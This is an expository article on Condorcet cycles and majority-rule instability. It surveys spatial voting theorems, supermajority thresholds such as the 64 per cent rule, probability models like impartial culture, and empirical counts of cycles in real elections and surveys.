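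In 1967 the American political economist Charles Plott showed how voters' preferences must balance around an undefeated point when those preferences are smooth. *Equilibrium under α-Majority Voting* (Slutsky, 1979) describes this balance as a condition on gradients, the directions in which voters would most like to move from the point. If the number of voters is odd and the point is one voter's ideal, the others must form pairs whose members want to move in exactly opposite directions. With Euclidean preferences, the point must lie on the line between the two ideal points of every pair. The paper also extends the condition to other majority thresholds.

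This symmetry is fragile. With seven voters, three lines must cross at the seventh voter's ideal point, and the balance is lost if one voter's ideal point moves slightly off the line. Four voters on a plane are an exception. If their ideal points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, its diagonals always cross, and a small shift only moves the crossing point. Osborne shows that if one ideal point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, it is undefeated.

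Whether an undefeated point exists also depends on how voters measure distance from their preferred policy. If they add the gap in the schools budget to the gap in the roads budget, the point that combines the median schools budget with the median roads budget is always undefeated. Osborne notes that an undefeated point is not guaranteed with three or more quantities.

Feld and colleagues explain that when an undefeated point exists and the number of Euclidean voters is odd, the majority always chooses whichever of two options is closer to that point, so majority preference is transitive. With an even number of voters, the undefeated point may not beat every other option. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026) prove in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* that a finite series of majority votes can still reach it from any starting point if it is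 the only undefeated point and lies in the interior of the policy space.

### Where majority votes can lead

When there is no undefeated point, a series of votes can take a group far from what any of its members want. Suppose a council has three voters, whose ideal budgets for schools and roads, in millions, are 10 and 10 for voter 1, 14 and 10 for voter 2, and 10 and 14 for voter 3. The present budget is 11 for schools and 11 for roads. The table gives the distance of each new budget from the three ideal points.

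| Budget (schools, roads) | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | In favour of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 11 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 | (present budget) |
| 12.9, 12.9 | 4.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 2 and 3 |
| 12.9, 7.2 | 4.03 | 3.01 | 7.39 | 1 and 2 |
| 7.2, 7.2 | 3.96 | 7.35 | 7.35 | 1 and 3 |
| 16.7, 16.7 | 9.48 | 7.22 | 7.22 | 2 and 3 |

After four votes, all three councillors are much worse off than at the start. Each proposal is nearly the mirror image of the previous budget across one side of the triangle. A point and its exact mirror image are equally far from the two councillors whose ideal points are at the ends of that side, so a proposal slightly closer to the side than the exact image wins both of their votes. If 100 voters shared each ideal point, every motion would pass by 200 votes to 100, so the same series of votes could happen under a two-thirds rule.

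McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that if voters have Euclidean preferences and no point is undefeated under simple majority rule, some series of majority votes leads from any point in the space to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that this holds for almost any two points under much weaker assumptions, namely that voters' preferences are continuous and no two coincide locally.

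Norman Schofield published another version in 1978 for differentiable preferences. He also gave conditions under which the policies can form a continuous path, so the drift can happen without large jumps. Jeffrey Banks later found and corrected errors in some of Schofield's proofs.

McKelvey's 1979 theorem also covers rules other than simple majority, but only those under which, if a group of voters is too small to win, the remaining voters can win. Supermajority rules do not meet this requirement. If a decision needs 67 votes out of 100, a group of 60 and the remaining 40 both fall short. The three groups of 100 show that drift can happen under a two-thirds rule, but the theorem does not imply that it usually does.

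### Assumptions about voters and agendas

The theorems prove that a path exists but don't predict that a legislature will follow it. They are most worrying if one person controls the agenda, and Feld and colleagues list the conditions that person would need. The agenda setter must know everybody's preferences. Voters must support any improvement, however slight, and must vote on each motion without looking ahead. The status quo must be voted on first, whereas Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts it last, so the final proposal has to beat it directly. There must also be no limit on how many proposals the setter makes or how far apart they are.

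Feld and colleagues also show that moving towards the centre is easier than moving away from it. They use the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. A policy can lose only to points that lie between it and its mirror image across some median line. Because every median line meets the yolk, the mirror image is further from the yolk's centre than the policy by at most twice the yolk's radius. The council's yolk has a radius of about 1.17 million, so one vote can move the budget at most 2.34 million further out. If the radius were 0.01 million, moving 10 million outwards would take at least 500 votes.

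The paradox also depends heavily on the assumption that voters support even slight improvements. No change in the table brings a councillor who supports it more than about 3 per cent closer to their ideal point. *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* (Crès and Tvede, 2025) proves that majority voting can be stable if voters are reluctant to make such small changes, perhaps because considering an alternative takes effort or its details are unclear. In one version of the model, a voter supports a new policy only if it is closer to their ideal point by some minimum proportion. If that proportion is 30 per cent, some policy is undefeated under simple majority rule, however many quantities are being decided. With two quantities, 14 per cent is enough.

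In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) found that foresight protects voters against an agenda setter less than was long thought. They describe Shepsle and Weingast's 1984 result that, if the agenda is fixed in advance and voters look ahead, the setter cannot obtain a policy that the status quo *covers*, meaning that the status quo beats the policy, and so does everything that beats the status quo. A setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote can get round this limit.

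Their introductory example has three voters with the rankings z, w, x, y; x, y, z, w; and y, z, w, x. The agenda setter has no vote and ranks the policies w, x, y, z. Policy z is in force, and all three voters prefer it to w. With three rounds of voting, the setter proposes y, then x, then w, and each proposal passes.

We can check this by working backwards. In the last round, w beats x by two votes to one. In the second round, voters know that if they reject x and keep y, the setter will propose x again and win, so they are choosing between w and x, and a majority prefers w. In the first round, keeping z would lead to y and then to x, while accepting y leads to w, so the same majority votes for y. The voters understand the whole sequence and still end up with a policy they all like less than the original.

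This works if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, the setter and a majority both prefer some other policy. Ali and colleagues show that this condition almost always holds when Euclidean voters decide three or more quantities, and that it holds when a group divides money. The result also requires a known final round. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models without a deadline in which the setter's power is severely limited because voters can always reopen the question.

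How unstable real assemblies are depends on procedure, information and voters' behavior, so the proofs do not determine it. Researchers have examined these factors in experiments and case histories.

### A threshold for every dimension

A higher threshold can guarantee an undefeated point, but how high it must be depends on the number of quantities. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved that with d quantities and n voters, every profile has an undefeated option if and only if the threshold q satisfies

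q > nd/(d + 1).

Greenberg assumes that the set of options is bounded, includes its edges and has no gaps or dents. Voters' preferences must be continuous and convex, meaning roughly that a compromise between two options is never worse than both. With one quantity, the threshold must exceed half, in line with the median voter theorem. With two it must exceed two thirds, and with nine, 90 per cent. In general, with d quantities it must exceed d/(d + 1), which is the (k − 1)/k bound for k = d + 1 separate options.

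For Euclidean preferences, the guarantee follows from the centrepoint theorem. For any n points in d dimensions, there is a central point such that every flat cut through it has at least n/(d + 1) of the points on each side, counting those on the cut. Suppose the points are the voters' ideal policies and the group adopts the central point as its policy. For any rival policy, consider the cut through the central point at right angles to the line joining the two policies. Voters whose ideal policies lie on this cut, or on the side away from the rival, are closer to the central point and so prefer it. There are at least n/(d + 1) such voters, so the rival gets at most nd/(d + 1) votes.

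Dividing a dollar shows why a lower threshold is not enough. Suppose n people vote on how to share a dollar, and each cares only about their own share. In any division somebody has a positive amount, and the other n − 1 people can all gain by splitting it among themselves. Any n − 1 shares determine the last one, so the problem has n − 1 dimensions, and Greenberg's formula requires more than n − 1 votes, which means unanimity. Under unanimity every division is undefeated, because any change leaves somebody with less.

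The votes can also form a cycle. Suppose 100 people are dividing $4,950, and their shares are $0, $1, $2 and so on up to $99. Somebody proposes taking the $99 from the person who has it and giving one dollar to each of the others. The motion passes by 99 votes to 1. The shares are again $0 to $99, but in different hands, so somebody can make the same proposal about the new holder of $99. After 100 such votes, each person has gained a dollar 99 times and lost $99 once, so everybody has the share they began with.

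Greenberg's bound gives the size of supermajority needed for a guarantee that covers every profile. When a decision involves many quantities, this requirement comes close to giving each voter a veto over changes to the status quo.

### The 64 per cent rule

A much lower threshold can prevent cycles if voters' views are similar enough. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, proved that a 64 per cent rule eliminates cycles, however many quantities are being decided, under one restriction on individual preferences and another on how those preferences vary across the population.

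The restriction on individuals requires that, for any two options, a flat cut through the space of voters' characteristics separate supporters of one from supporters of the other. With Euclidean preferences, a voter's characteristic is their ideal point, and the cut is the line halfway between the two options, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Crès and Tvede trace these preferences, called intermediate preferences, to Grandmont's 1978 work.

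The restriction on the population is that voters form a continuous distribution with a concave density. Midway between any two kinds of voter, the density must be at least the average of the densities at the two ends, so views can cluster around one region but not around several separate ones. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, relaxed this restriction by showing that the 64 per cent result still holds if only the logarithm of the density is concave, which admits the bell-shaped normal distribution. The paper also proves that the mean voter's favourite option is unbeatable at 64 per cent.

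Suppose the policy is at the mean of the voters' ideal points, the population's centre of mass, and somebody proposes a rival. The rival's supporters all lie on its side of the cut halfway between the two policies. Sliding this cut back to the mean can only add voters to that side. The rival's support is therefore no larger than the bigger part of a population cut through its centre of mass.

How unequal can the two parts be? On a triangle with voters spread evenly over it, the centre of mass is one third of the way up from the base. A cut through it parallel to the base leaves a smaller triangle at the top, with two thirds of the original height and so (2/3)², or 4/9, of the voters. The part below has 5/9, about 55.6 per cent. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that no evenly filled convex region on a plane does worse. In d dimensions the worst shape is a cone, and the larger part has a share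 of

1 − (d/(d + 1))^d.

| Quantities (d) | Greenberg's bound, d/(d + 1) | Bound for an even spread, 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 63.0% |

As d grows, the bound for an even spread rises towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 per cent, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The figure of 64 per cent comes from this limit.

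When the density of ideal points is uneven, a policy at the mean needs a slightly higher figure than the table gives. We can picture a concave density as a hill above the space of ideal points, whose height at each point shows how many voters are there. The solid hill is an evenly filled convex body with one extra dimension, so the bound for d + 1 applies. With one quantity, the figure is 55.6 per cent instead of 50. The limit is still 63.2 per cent, even when only the logarithm of the density is concave.

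The same argument rules out cycles. If the mean voter did not prefer x to y, the supporters of x could make up at most 63.2 per cent of the population. So whenever x beats y at a 64 per cent threshold, the mean voter prefers x to y. Every collective decision agrees with the mean voter's consistent ranking, so the decisions cannot form a cycle. A series of votes also cannot lead to a policy that the mean voter likes less than the starting point. Broken chains are still possible, because the mean voter may prefer x to z without 64 per cent of the population agreeing.

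The guarantee fails when the population is polarised. Suppose 70 per cent of voters want to spend nothing on a project and 30 per cent want to spend 10 million. The mean voter's favourite is 3 million, but 70 per cent prefer zero, which is enough to defeat it at a 64 per cent threshold. There is still no cycle, because the options lie on a line. When voters decide two quantities and form three equal clusters at the corners of a triangle, every policy loses to some other by two thirds of the votes, as in the council's case. In d dimensions, d + 1 equal clusters can raise the required threshold back to Greenberg's bound. A 64 per cent rule is therefore least reliable for groups split into several distinct camps.

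Coggins and Perali (1998), in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, find that the supermajority rule Venice adopted in 1268 for electing its doge, or head of state, agrees with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula. They argue that the rule contributed to the city's centuries of political stability. According to Generalist Academy's *The election of the doge* (2020), the election passed through a series of committees, and 25 of the last 41 electors had to agree on the winner.

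That requirement is 61 per cent, which is above the even-spread bound for up to seven quantities and just below it for eight. Venice would have needed 26 votes to exceed the general limit of 63.2 per cent. This close match does not show that the theorem explains the city's stability, because the theorem also requires the electors' views to have no separate clusters, and Venetian politics had factions.

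*How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* offers an explanation based on those factions. It models an assembly with two of them, which draws delegates by lot and then requires a supermajority of the delegates to elect a winner. In the model, a minority's chance of winning varies with the number of delegates and the threshold. The paper argues that combining lots with a supermajority shared representation more fairly and may have helped to keep the republic stable. The model has only two factions and two candidates, so no cycle can arise, and on this account the supermajority would have been useful for a reason unrelated to Condorcet's paradox.

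## Calculations of how often cycles should occur

A hundred options can form a cycle at a 99 per cent threshold, but only if the voters' rankings form a very unusual pattern. Calculating how likely such patterns are requires a probability model, which is a rule for drawing voters' rankings at random. The simplest kind assigns a probability to each possible ranking and draws each voter's ranking independently. Social choice theorists call such a set of probabilities a *culture*. The chance of a cycle can range from zero to almost one depending on the culture, so an estimate is hard to interpret without knowing which culture it assumes.

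### Every ranking equally likely

The best-known model is *impartial culture*, in which each voter is equally likely to hold any of the possible rankings. With three voters and three options, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles. A cycle occurs only if the voters hold three different rankings that are rotations of one another, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. There are two such sets of rankings and six ways to assign each set to the voters, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6 per cent, have a cycle.

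For a large electorate, we can start with the chance that A is the Condorcet winner. Each voter gets a score of +1 if they prefer A to B and −1 if not, and a second score for A against C in the same way. The two scores agree if the voter ranks A first or last, which has probability 2/3, and disagree if A is in the middle. Their correlation is therefore 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A's leads over B and C are the sums of these scores, and with many voters they follow a joint normal distribution with the same correlation.

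A is the Condorcet winner if both leads are positive. If the leads were independent, the chance would be one quarter, which we can picture as a 90-degree slice of a circle. A correlation of 1/3 widens the slice by arcsin(1/3), or about 19.47 degrees, so the chance is 109.47/360, or 30.4 per cent. The same is true of B and C, and at most one option can be the Condorcet winner, so the three chances add up to 91.23 per cent. The remaining 8.77 per cent is the chance of a cycle. The exact expression is

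1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3).

Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, credits the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud with first calculating this limit, in 1952. The paper also explains why the limit is far below 25 per cent, even though two of the eight possible patterns of results in three pairwise votes are cycles. Each voter's ranking is consistent, so an option that beats one rival is more likely to beat the other, which makes cycles less likely than the other patterns. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, give a rigorous proof of the limit for both odd and even numbers of voters.

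### More options and more voters

The chance that there is no Condorcet winner rises quickly with the number of options. The table's figures for 25 voters come from simulations by Merrill (1984) in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*. Its figures for a very large electorate come from Harrison-Trainor.

| Options | No Condorcet winner, 25 voters | No Condorcet winner, very large electorate |
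|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 24.2% | 25.1% |
| 7 | 35.7% | 36.9% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 48.9% |

With four or more options, these figures understate the chance of a cycle, because the options that lose to a Condorcet winner can still form a cycle among themselves.

The number of voters matters much less than the number of options. With three options, the chance of a cycle is 5.6 per cent for three voters, 6.9 per cent for five and 8.2 per cent for fifteen, which is already close to the limit. In 1974 Jerry Kelly conjectured that, under impartial culture, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely whenever the number of options or voters grows. Kim and Shin proved this for odd numbers of voters in *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates* (2026). With at least three voters, adding an option always makes a Condorcet winner less likely,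 and with at least three options, so does adding two voters.

To produce random rankings, their proofs have each voter give every option a random score between 0 and 1 and rank the options by score. If a voter gives A a score of 0.8, each rival has an 80 per cent chance of ranking below A on that ballot. Once we fix A's scores, its contests with different rivals are independent. So if W is A's chance of beating one rival, its chance of beating all m − 1 of them is W^(m − 1). Averaging this over all the scores A might receive and multiplying by m gives the probability that a Condorcet winner exists.

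To compare electorates of different sizes, Kim and Shin add one voter to an even-numbered group or remove one from it. An added voter can change a result only if the group is tied. An odd-numbered group cannot tie, so their method does not extend to even electorates.

### Few voters and very many options

A small group may have to choose from a very long list. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives*, gives the example of friends looking for a holiday rental on a large website. Researchers had conjectured since 1968 that under impartial culture the chance of a Condorcet winner falls to zero as the list grows. Robert May (not the Kenneth May of the majority-rule theorem) proved this, and found the rate of decline for three voters. Sauermann found it for every odd number of voters. With n voters and m options, the chance is roughly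 a constant times

m^(−(n − 1)/(n + 1)).

For three voters the constant is about 2.78 and the exponent is −1/2, so with 10,000 rentals the chance is about 2.8 per cent.

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose three friends each rank a rental in the top 1 per cent of 10,000. The chance that a given pair of friends both prefer a particular rival is about 1 in 10,000, so probably about one rival defeats the rental with that pair's votes. A rental ranked much lower is almost certain to lose to some rival. The chance that all three friends place a given rental in their top 1 per cent is one in a million. With 10,000 rentals, the chance that at least one qualifies is therefore about 1 per cent. The exact figure is 2.78 times as large.

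With five voters the exponent is −2/3, and it approaches −1 as the number of voters grows. Sauermann expects real friends to do better than this, because some rentals are better than others and people who like beaches tend to rank all the beach houses highly.

### Every distribution of votes equally likely

Impartial culture assigns each voter one of the six rankings independently and with equal probability, so in a large electorate almost exactly a sixth of the voters hold each ranking. A rival model, *impartial anonymous culture*, makes every possible set of totals for the six rankings equally likely. Three voters can produce 56 such sets, of which two, or 3.6 per cent, are cycles. Cycles are rarer than under impartial culture because voters agree more often. All three voters hold the same ranking in 6 cases out of 56, compared with 6 out of 216 under impartial culture.

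In a large electorate, the chance of a cycle under this model is 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. We can derive this from a condition that List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, credits to Nicholas Miller. We first cancel voters with opposite rankings against each other, as in Xefteris's test for transitivity. A cycle exists exactly when the remaining voters hold all three rankings of one circle and fewer than half of them hold each ranking.

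The six rankings form three opposite pairs, and in each pair either ranking is equally likely to have more voters. All the remaining voters therefore belong to the same circle with probability 2/8, or 1/4. If they do, every division of them among the three rankings is equally likely, as if we had broken a stick at two random points. The left piece is longer than half the stick if both breaks fall in the right half, which has a probability of 1/4. The other two pieces have the same chance, and only one piece can be that long, so the probability that no piece is longer than half is 1 − 3/4, or 1/4. A cycle requires both conditions, so its probability is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16.

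Under impartial culture, every pair of candidates is almost tied, and chance decides which one leads. With a million voters, the typical lead is about 1,000 votes. Under impartial anonymous culture, the totals can be very unequal, so a cycle can have large majorities. This difference matters when a decision requires more than a bare majority.

### Voters with positions

Neither model accounts for the tendency of people who agree on one comparison to agree on others. Spatial models do this by drawing each voter's ideal point at random and ranking the options by their distance from it. Tideman and Plassmann (2012), in *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections*, compared twelve models with ranked ballots from real elections and found that a spatial model fitted best. For three candidates, it gives a 5 per cent chance of a cycle with 100 voters, 0.5 per cent with 1,000 and 0.06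 per cent with 10,000. In Merrill's spatial simulations, with 201 voters and five candidates, at most 2 per cent of cases had no Condorcet winner, whether the candidates differed in two dimensions or four.

This is compatible with McKelvey's theorem, by which majority votes over a policy space can usually lead from any policy to any other. Merrill draws voters' ideal points from a normal distribution, which is symmetric about its centre. With many voters, the centre is therefore almost a median in every direction, and a majority nearly always prefers the option closer to it. Cycles are still possible among options at almost the same distance from the centre. An agenda setter could look for such options, but a few randomly placed candidates are unlikely to form a cycle.

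Cycles remain common even in spatial models when a small group chooses among many options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations by Brandt and Seedig with 15 voters, in which a Condorcet winner existed in 98 per cent of cases with three options and 59 per cent with fifty.

### Is impartial culture the worst case?

Impartial culture is widely regarded as unrealistic, but it remains in use partly because it comes close to a worst case for cycles. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved a precise version of this for three options. If the culture's own majority preferences are transitive, with ties allowed, then in the limit of a large electorate the chance of a cycle is at most 8.77 per cent. It is above zero only if all three pairs are exactly tied in the culture.

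One decided pair is enough to prevent cycles. Suppose the culture has a majority for A over B. A cycle that includes this result also requires B to beat C and C to beat A. Because the culture's majority preferences are transitive, it must favour C over B, A over C, or both, and either result breaks the cycle. A large electorate reproduces any such majority. If each voter has a 51 per cent chance of preferring A to C, A's expected lead among a million voters is 20,000 votes, and random variation typically changes it by only about 1,000.

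List calls impartial culture an unstable limiting case, because small changes to it can move the chance of a cycle to zero or one. Each of the six rankings starts with a probability of about 16.7 per cent. If we raise x, y, z by one percentage point and lower z, x, y by the same amount, x and y each have an expected 51 per cent against z. In a large enough electorate, z almost certainly loses to both, so there is no cycle. But if we raise all three rankings of one circle by a point and lower the other three, x has an expected 51 per cent against y, as does y against z and z against x, and a cycle becomes almost certain. List argues that the first kind of change is more plausible, because it requires less coincidence and cycles seem rare in practice.

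The worst-case theorem does not hold for electorates of a fixed size. Tsetlin and colleagues give a counterexample in which just over half the population ranks the options A, B, C, and just under a quarter holds each of the rankings C, A, B and B, C, A. A beats B and B beats C by about three to one, but A and C are almost tied. In a sample of 1,001 voters, the first two results are almost certain. If A and C are close enough to tied in the population, C beats A in about half of these samples, which nearly always completes a cycle. For more than three options, Tsetlin and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that impartial culture is the worst case in the limit of large electorates.

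Sauermann proved that a Condorcet winner is least likely when voters draw their rankings, with equal probability, only from the cyclic shifts of one ranking. For three voters and three options, this gives a 22 per cent chance of a cycle, four times the figure for impartial culture. For three friends and 10,000 rentals, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls from 2.8 per cent under impartial culture to about 0.03 per cent. The result refutes a claim by William Gehrlein, who wrote a standard book on the subject, that impartial culture gives a lower bound for the chance of a Condorcet winner.

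### Supermajorities

Under impartial culture, any fixed supermajority threshold prevents cycles in a large enough electorate, but only because almost no option reaches the threshold against another. With 10,000 voters, one option typically leads another by about 100 votes, while a 54 per cent threshold requires a lead of 800.

Balasko and Cres (1997), in *The probability of condorcet cycles and super majority rules*, used a model in which larger majorities are possible. They considered every way of dividing a population among the possible rankings and measured the proportion of these divisions that produce a cycle. This is the large-electorate version of the model that gives 6.25 per cent. With m options there are m! possible rankings (m! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m). If the threshold is a share t of the votes, then, as MacIver reports the result, the probability of a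 cycle is at most

m! × ((1 − t)/0.4714)^(m!).

When t is above about 52.9 per cent, the fraction in brackets is less than 1. The exponent m! grows so fast that the bound eventually becomes tiny. Balasko and Cres concluded that cycles are rare at thresholds above 53 per cent.

MacIver objects that the bound is useless for short lists of options. The table gives the bound's value at a 54 per cent threshold and the share of pairs expected to be decided at that threshold under the same model.

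| Options | Bound on the probability of a cycle | Pairs decided |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.18 | 85% |
| 4 | 13.34 | 70% |
| 5 | 6.36 | 38% |
| 6 | 0.000016 | 3% |

The bound is at least 1 for three, four or five options, so it doesn't restrict the probability of a cycle. For six options, it limits that probability to about 1.6 in 100,000.

For three options we can calculate the chance exactly. In the cycle where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, voters with the rankings xyz, yzx or zxy oppose one step, and all other voters oppose two. The opposition to the three steps therefore adds up to 1 plus the share of those other voters. For the cycle to occur, the share of voters opposing each step can be at most 1 − t. The shares of the three other rankings and the three amounts by which opposition to each step falls short of 1 − t are six quantities that cannot be negative, and they add up to 3(1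 − t) − 1, or 2 − 3t.

The six original shares cannot be negative either, and they add up to 1. The divisions that produce this cycle therefore form a copy of the whole set of divisions, shrunk to a fraction 2 − 3t of its size in each of five dimensions. Counting the cycle in the opposite direction as well, the probability is

2(2 − 3t)^5.

The chance of a three-option cycle is 1/16 at a bare majority, as before, 1.6 per cent at 54 per cent, 0.06 per cent at 60 per cent, and zero at two thirds. About a quarter of three-option cycles therefore remain at a 54 per cent threshold, which agrees with MacIver's simulations. He found that the threshold must be about 59 per cent for three options and 57 per cent for four to reduce the chance of a cycle to one in a thousand.

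The last column of the table shows why the bound falls sharply for longer lists. With six options there are 720 rankings, and 360 of them place x above y. When we divide a population at random among so many rankings, the differences mostly average out, so support for x over y is usually close to half. At a 54 per cent threshold, only about 3 per cent of pairs have a winner with six options, and fewer than one in 50 million with seven.

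Tovey (1997), in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*, reached this conclusion by a different analysis of the model. As the number of options grows, cycles become rare at every threshold above one half, but for the "disappointing reason that preferences are rare". Under simple majority rule, where every pair still has a winner, the probability of a cycle approaches one. With many options, requiring a slightly larger majority therefore mostly leaves the group with no ranking, and the model gives no reason to think it turns cyclic preferences into a consistent ranking.

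### What the models leave out

These calculations are most useful as benchmarks. If cycles among three options occurred in far more than 9 per cent of large elections, impartial culture, in which voters are independent and all rankings are equally likely, could not explain it. A much lower rate would be less informative because, as Tsetlin and colleagues point out, almost any departure from impartial culture makes cycles less likely. A model can therefore produce a realistically low rate without describing how people form their preferences.

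The models also assume that voters form their rankings independently and that nobody selects the options with the result in mind. But legislators follow their parties, persuade each other, and can draft an amendment to create a cycle. MacIver qualifies his own recommendation of a 60 per cent threshold for similar reasons, since no real population is a uniform random draw and candidates may be chosen to manipulate the electorate. Measuring how much these departures matter requires records of actual votes.

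## Records of elections and surveys

Most election results cannot reveal a cycle, because a ballot with a single cross shows which candidate the voter chose but not how that voter would choose between the others. To know whether B would beat C, we also need the views of A's supporters. Researchers therefore look for ranked ballots or surveys in which people rate every party or candidate. They have found few cycles in large elections. The two best documented American cycles would both have disappeared if a candidate had needed 50.2 per cent of the head-to-head vote to beat a rival.

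### Turning ballots into pairwise votes

A ranked ballot gives the voter's preference on every pair of candidates it lists. Many voters leave some candidates off, and researchers have to decide how to interpret the blanks. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, treat the missing candidates as tied for last place. A ballot that ranks only A then counts for A against B and against C, but for neither candidate in the comparison between B and C. Some blanks result from limits on how many candidates a voter may rank. Minneapolis allows only three, however many are running, and such limits prevented a complete ranking in 72 of the 182 elections that Graham-Squire and McCune collected.

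Surveys can avoid the problem by asking respondents to rate each party. A respondent who rates A 8, B 6 and C 3 prefers A to B and B to C, and equal ratings mean indifference. But the respondents are only a sample of the electorate, and Regenwetter et al. point out that a sample's majority preference can differ from the population's. When two parties are nearly tied, a survey may show a cycle that doesn't exist in the electorate, or miss one that does.

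Approval ballots, on which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, contain less information than ranked ballots. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* uses a statistical method to reconstruct rankings that could have produced such ballots. The method suited seven of ten elections, and the reconstructed majority preferences were transitive in six of those seven. These results depend on the method's assumptions as well as the votes.

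Studies also count different things. Some count elections without a Condorcet winner, a measure that can include exact ties and miss cycles among the losing candidates. Others report the share of elections that contain a cycle, or the share of three-candidate sets that are cyclic. The share of sets is usually lower, because an election with dozens of sets contains a cycle if even one of them is cyclic.

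### How often cycles turn up

One of the highest rates of cycles in real elections comes from a 2014 review of 37 studies. They covered 265 elections, large and small, of which 25 (9.4 per cent) had a cycle. This is close to the 8.8 per cent that impartial culture predicts for three options, but the match means little, because researchers have more reason to write about an election if they find a cycle in it. Gehrlein (2006) also surveyed the empirical studies in *Condorcet's Paradox* and concluded that cycles do not seem widespread, although some actual elections clearly had one.

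Collections that include every available set of ballots avoid most of this bias. Tideman and Plassmann extracted 883 three-candidate contests, with 350 to 1,957 voters each, from the ranked ballots of 84 elections in the records of the Electoral Reform Society, a British organisation. About six of the contests, or 0.7 per cent, were cyclic. They did the same with the American National Election Studies from 1970 to 2004, surveys that ask people how warmly they feel towards politicians, and found cycles in 0.4 per cent of cases. The 883 contests are not independent, since an election with ten candidates contains 120 sets of three, all ranked by the same voters.

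Graham-Squire and McCune gathered ballots from 182 American political elections, only one of which lacked a Condorcet winner. A later version of the database has 189 elections, still with one cycle. They included only races in which nobody had a majority of first-place votes, because a candidate with such a majority beats everyone else. They estimate that they left out at least 100 races, and counting those would bring the rate below one in 280.

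Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, tested a new voting method on larger collections and reported how many contests had no Condorcet winner.

| Collection | Contests | Average candidates | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |
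| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

The averages for the online polls cover only polls with a Condorcet winner, and the last column can include exact ties as well as cycles.

The Australian collection starts too late to include the country's most likely case of a Condorcet cycle, the contest for the seat of Prahran in the 2014 Victorian state election. The Greens beat the Liberals there by fewer than 300 votes, and the Liberals would have beaten Labor by 25. Nobody counted the Greens against Labor, but Liberal voters usually prefer Labor to the Greens, so Labor would probably have won that contest and completed the cycle.

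The online polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website for ranked polls. Its operator, Andrew Myers, analysed 10,354 nonpolitical polls in 2024. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, he found no Condorcet winner in 17 per cent of polls with at least 10 votes and in 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300. The share was 2.1 per cent for polls with at least 100 votes.

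Exact ties are common in small groups, but they explain only part of the drop. Under impartial culture, a large poll with seven to ten options would still lack a Condorcet winner 37 to 49 per cent of the time. The observed rate is much lower, which suggests that most of these groups lean one way on most pairs. Chance can obscure such a leaning when only a handful of people vote, but it rarely does so with a few hundred voters.

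The rate also depends on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a Condorcet winner in 86 per cent of a varied set of rankings that includes sports results, but in only 37 per cent of its rankings of cities. In another 28 per cent of the city rankings, some city is undefeated but ties with a rival. In the remaining 35 per cent, every city loses to another, so there must be a cycle. The corresponding remainder for the whole dataset is 6 per cent.

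### Surveys of national elections

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, looked for cycles in 253 national elections in 59 countries. They used post-election surveys from 1996 to 2021, with 424,413 respondents, about 1,730 per election. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella converted each person's ratings into a ranking, with unrated parties last.

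All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winer, as did 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru's 2011 election, but its cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for voters under-represented in the survey. They also looked for cycles among lower-ranked options. Of the 8,099 sets of three options in the elections, five (0.06 per cent) were cyclic.

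To check how far these results depended on who happened to answer, 10,000 new samples were drawn from each survey's respondents, and the same person could appear more than once in a sample. For 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the new samples had a cycle. The doubtful cases were Peru's 2011 parliamentary election, with cycles in about 18 per cent of samples, and Iceland's in 2003, with about 11 per cent. Weighting removed the cycles from Peru's samples but produced them in 11.4 per cent of the samples for Croatia in 2007. Giving unrated parties their median rating, instead of last place, hardly changed the number of cycles.

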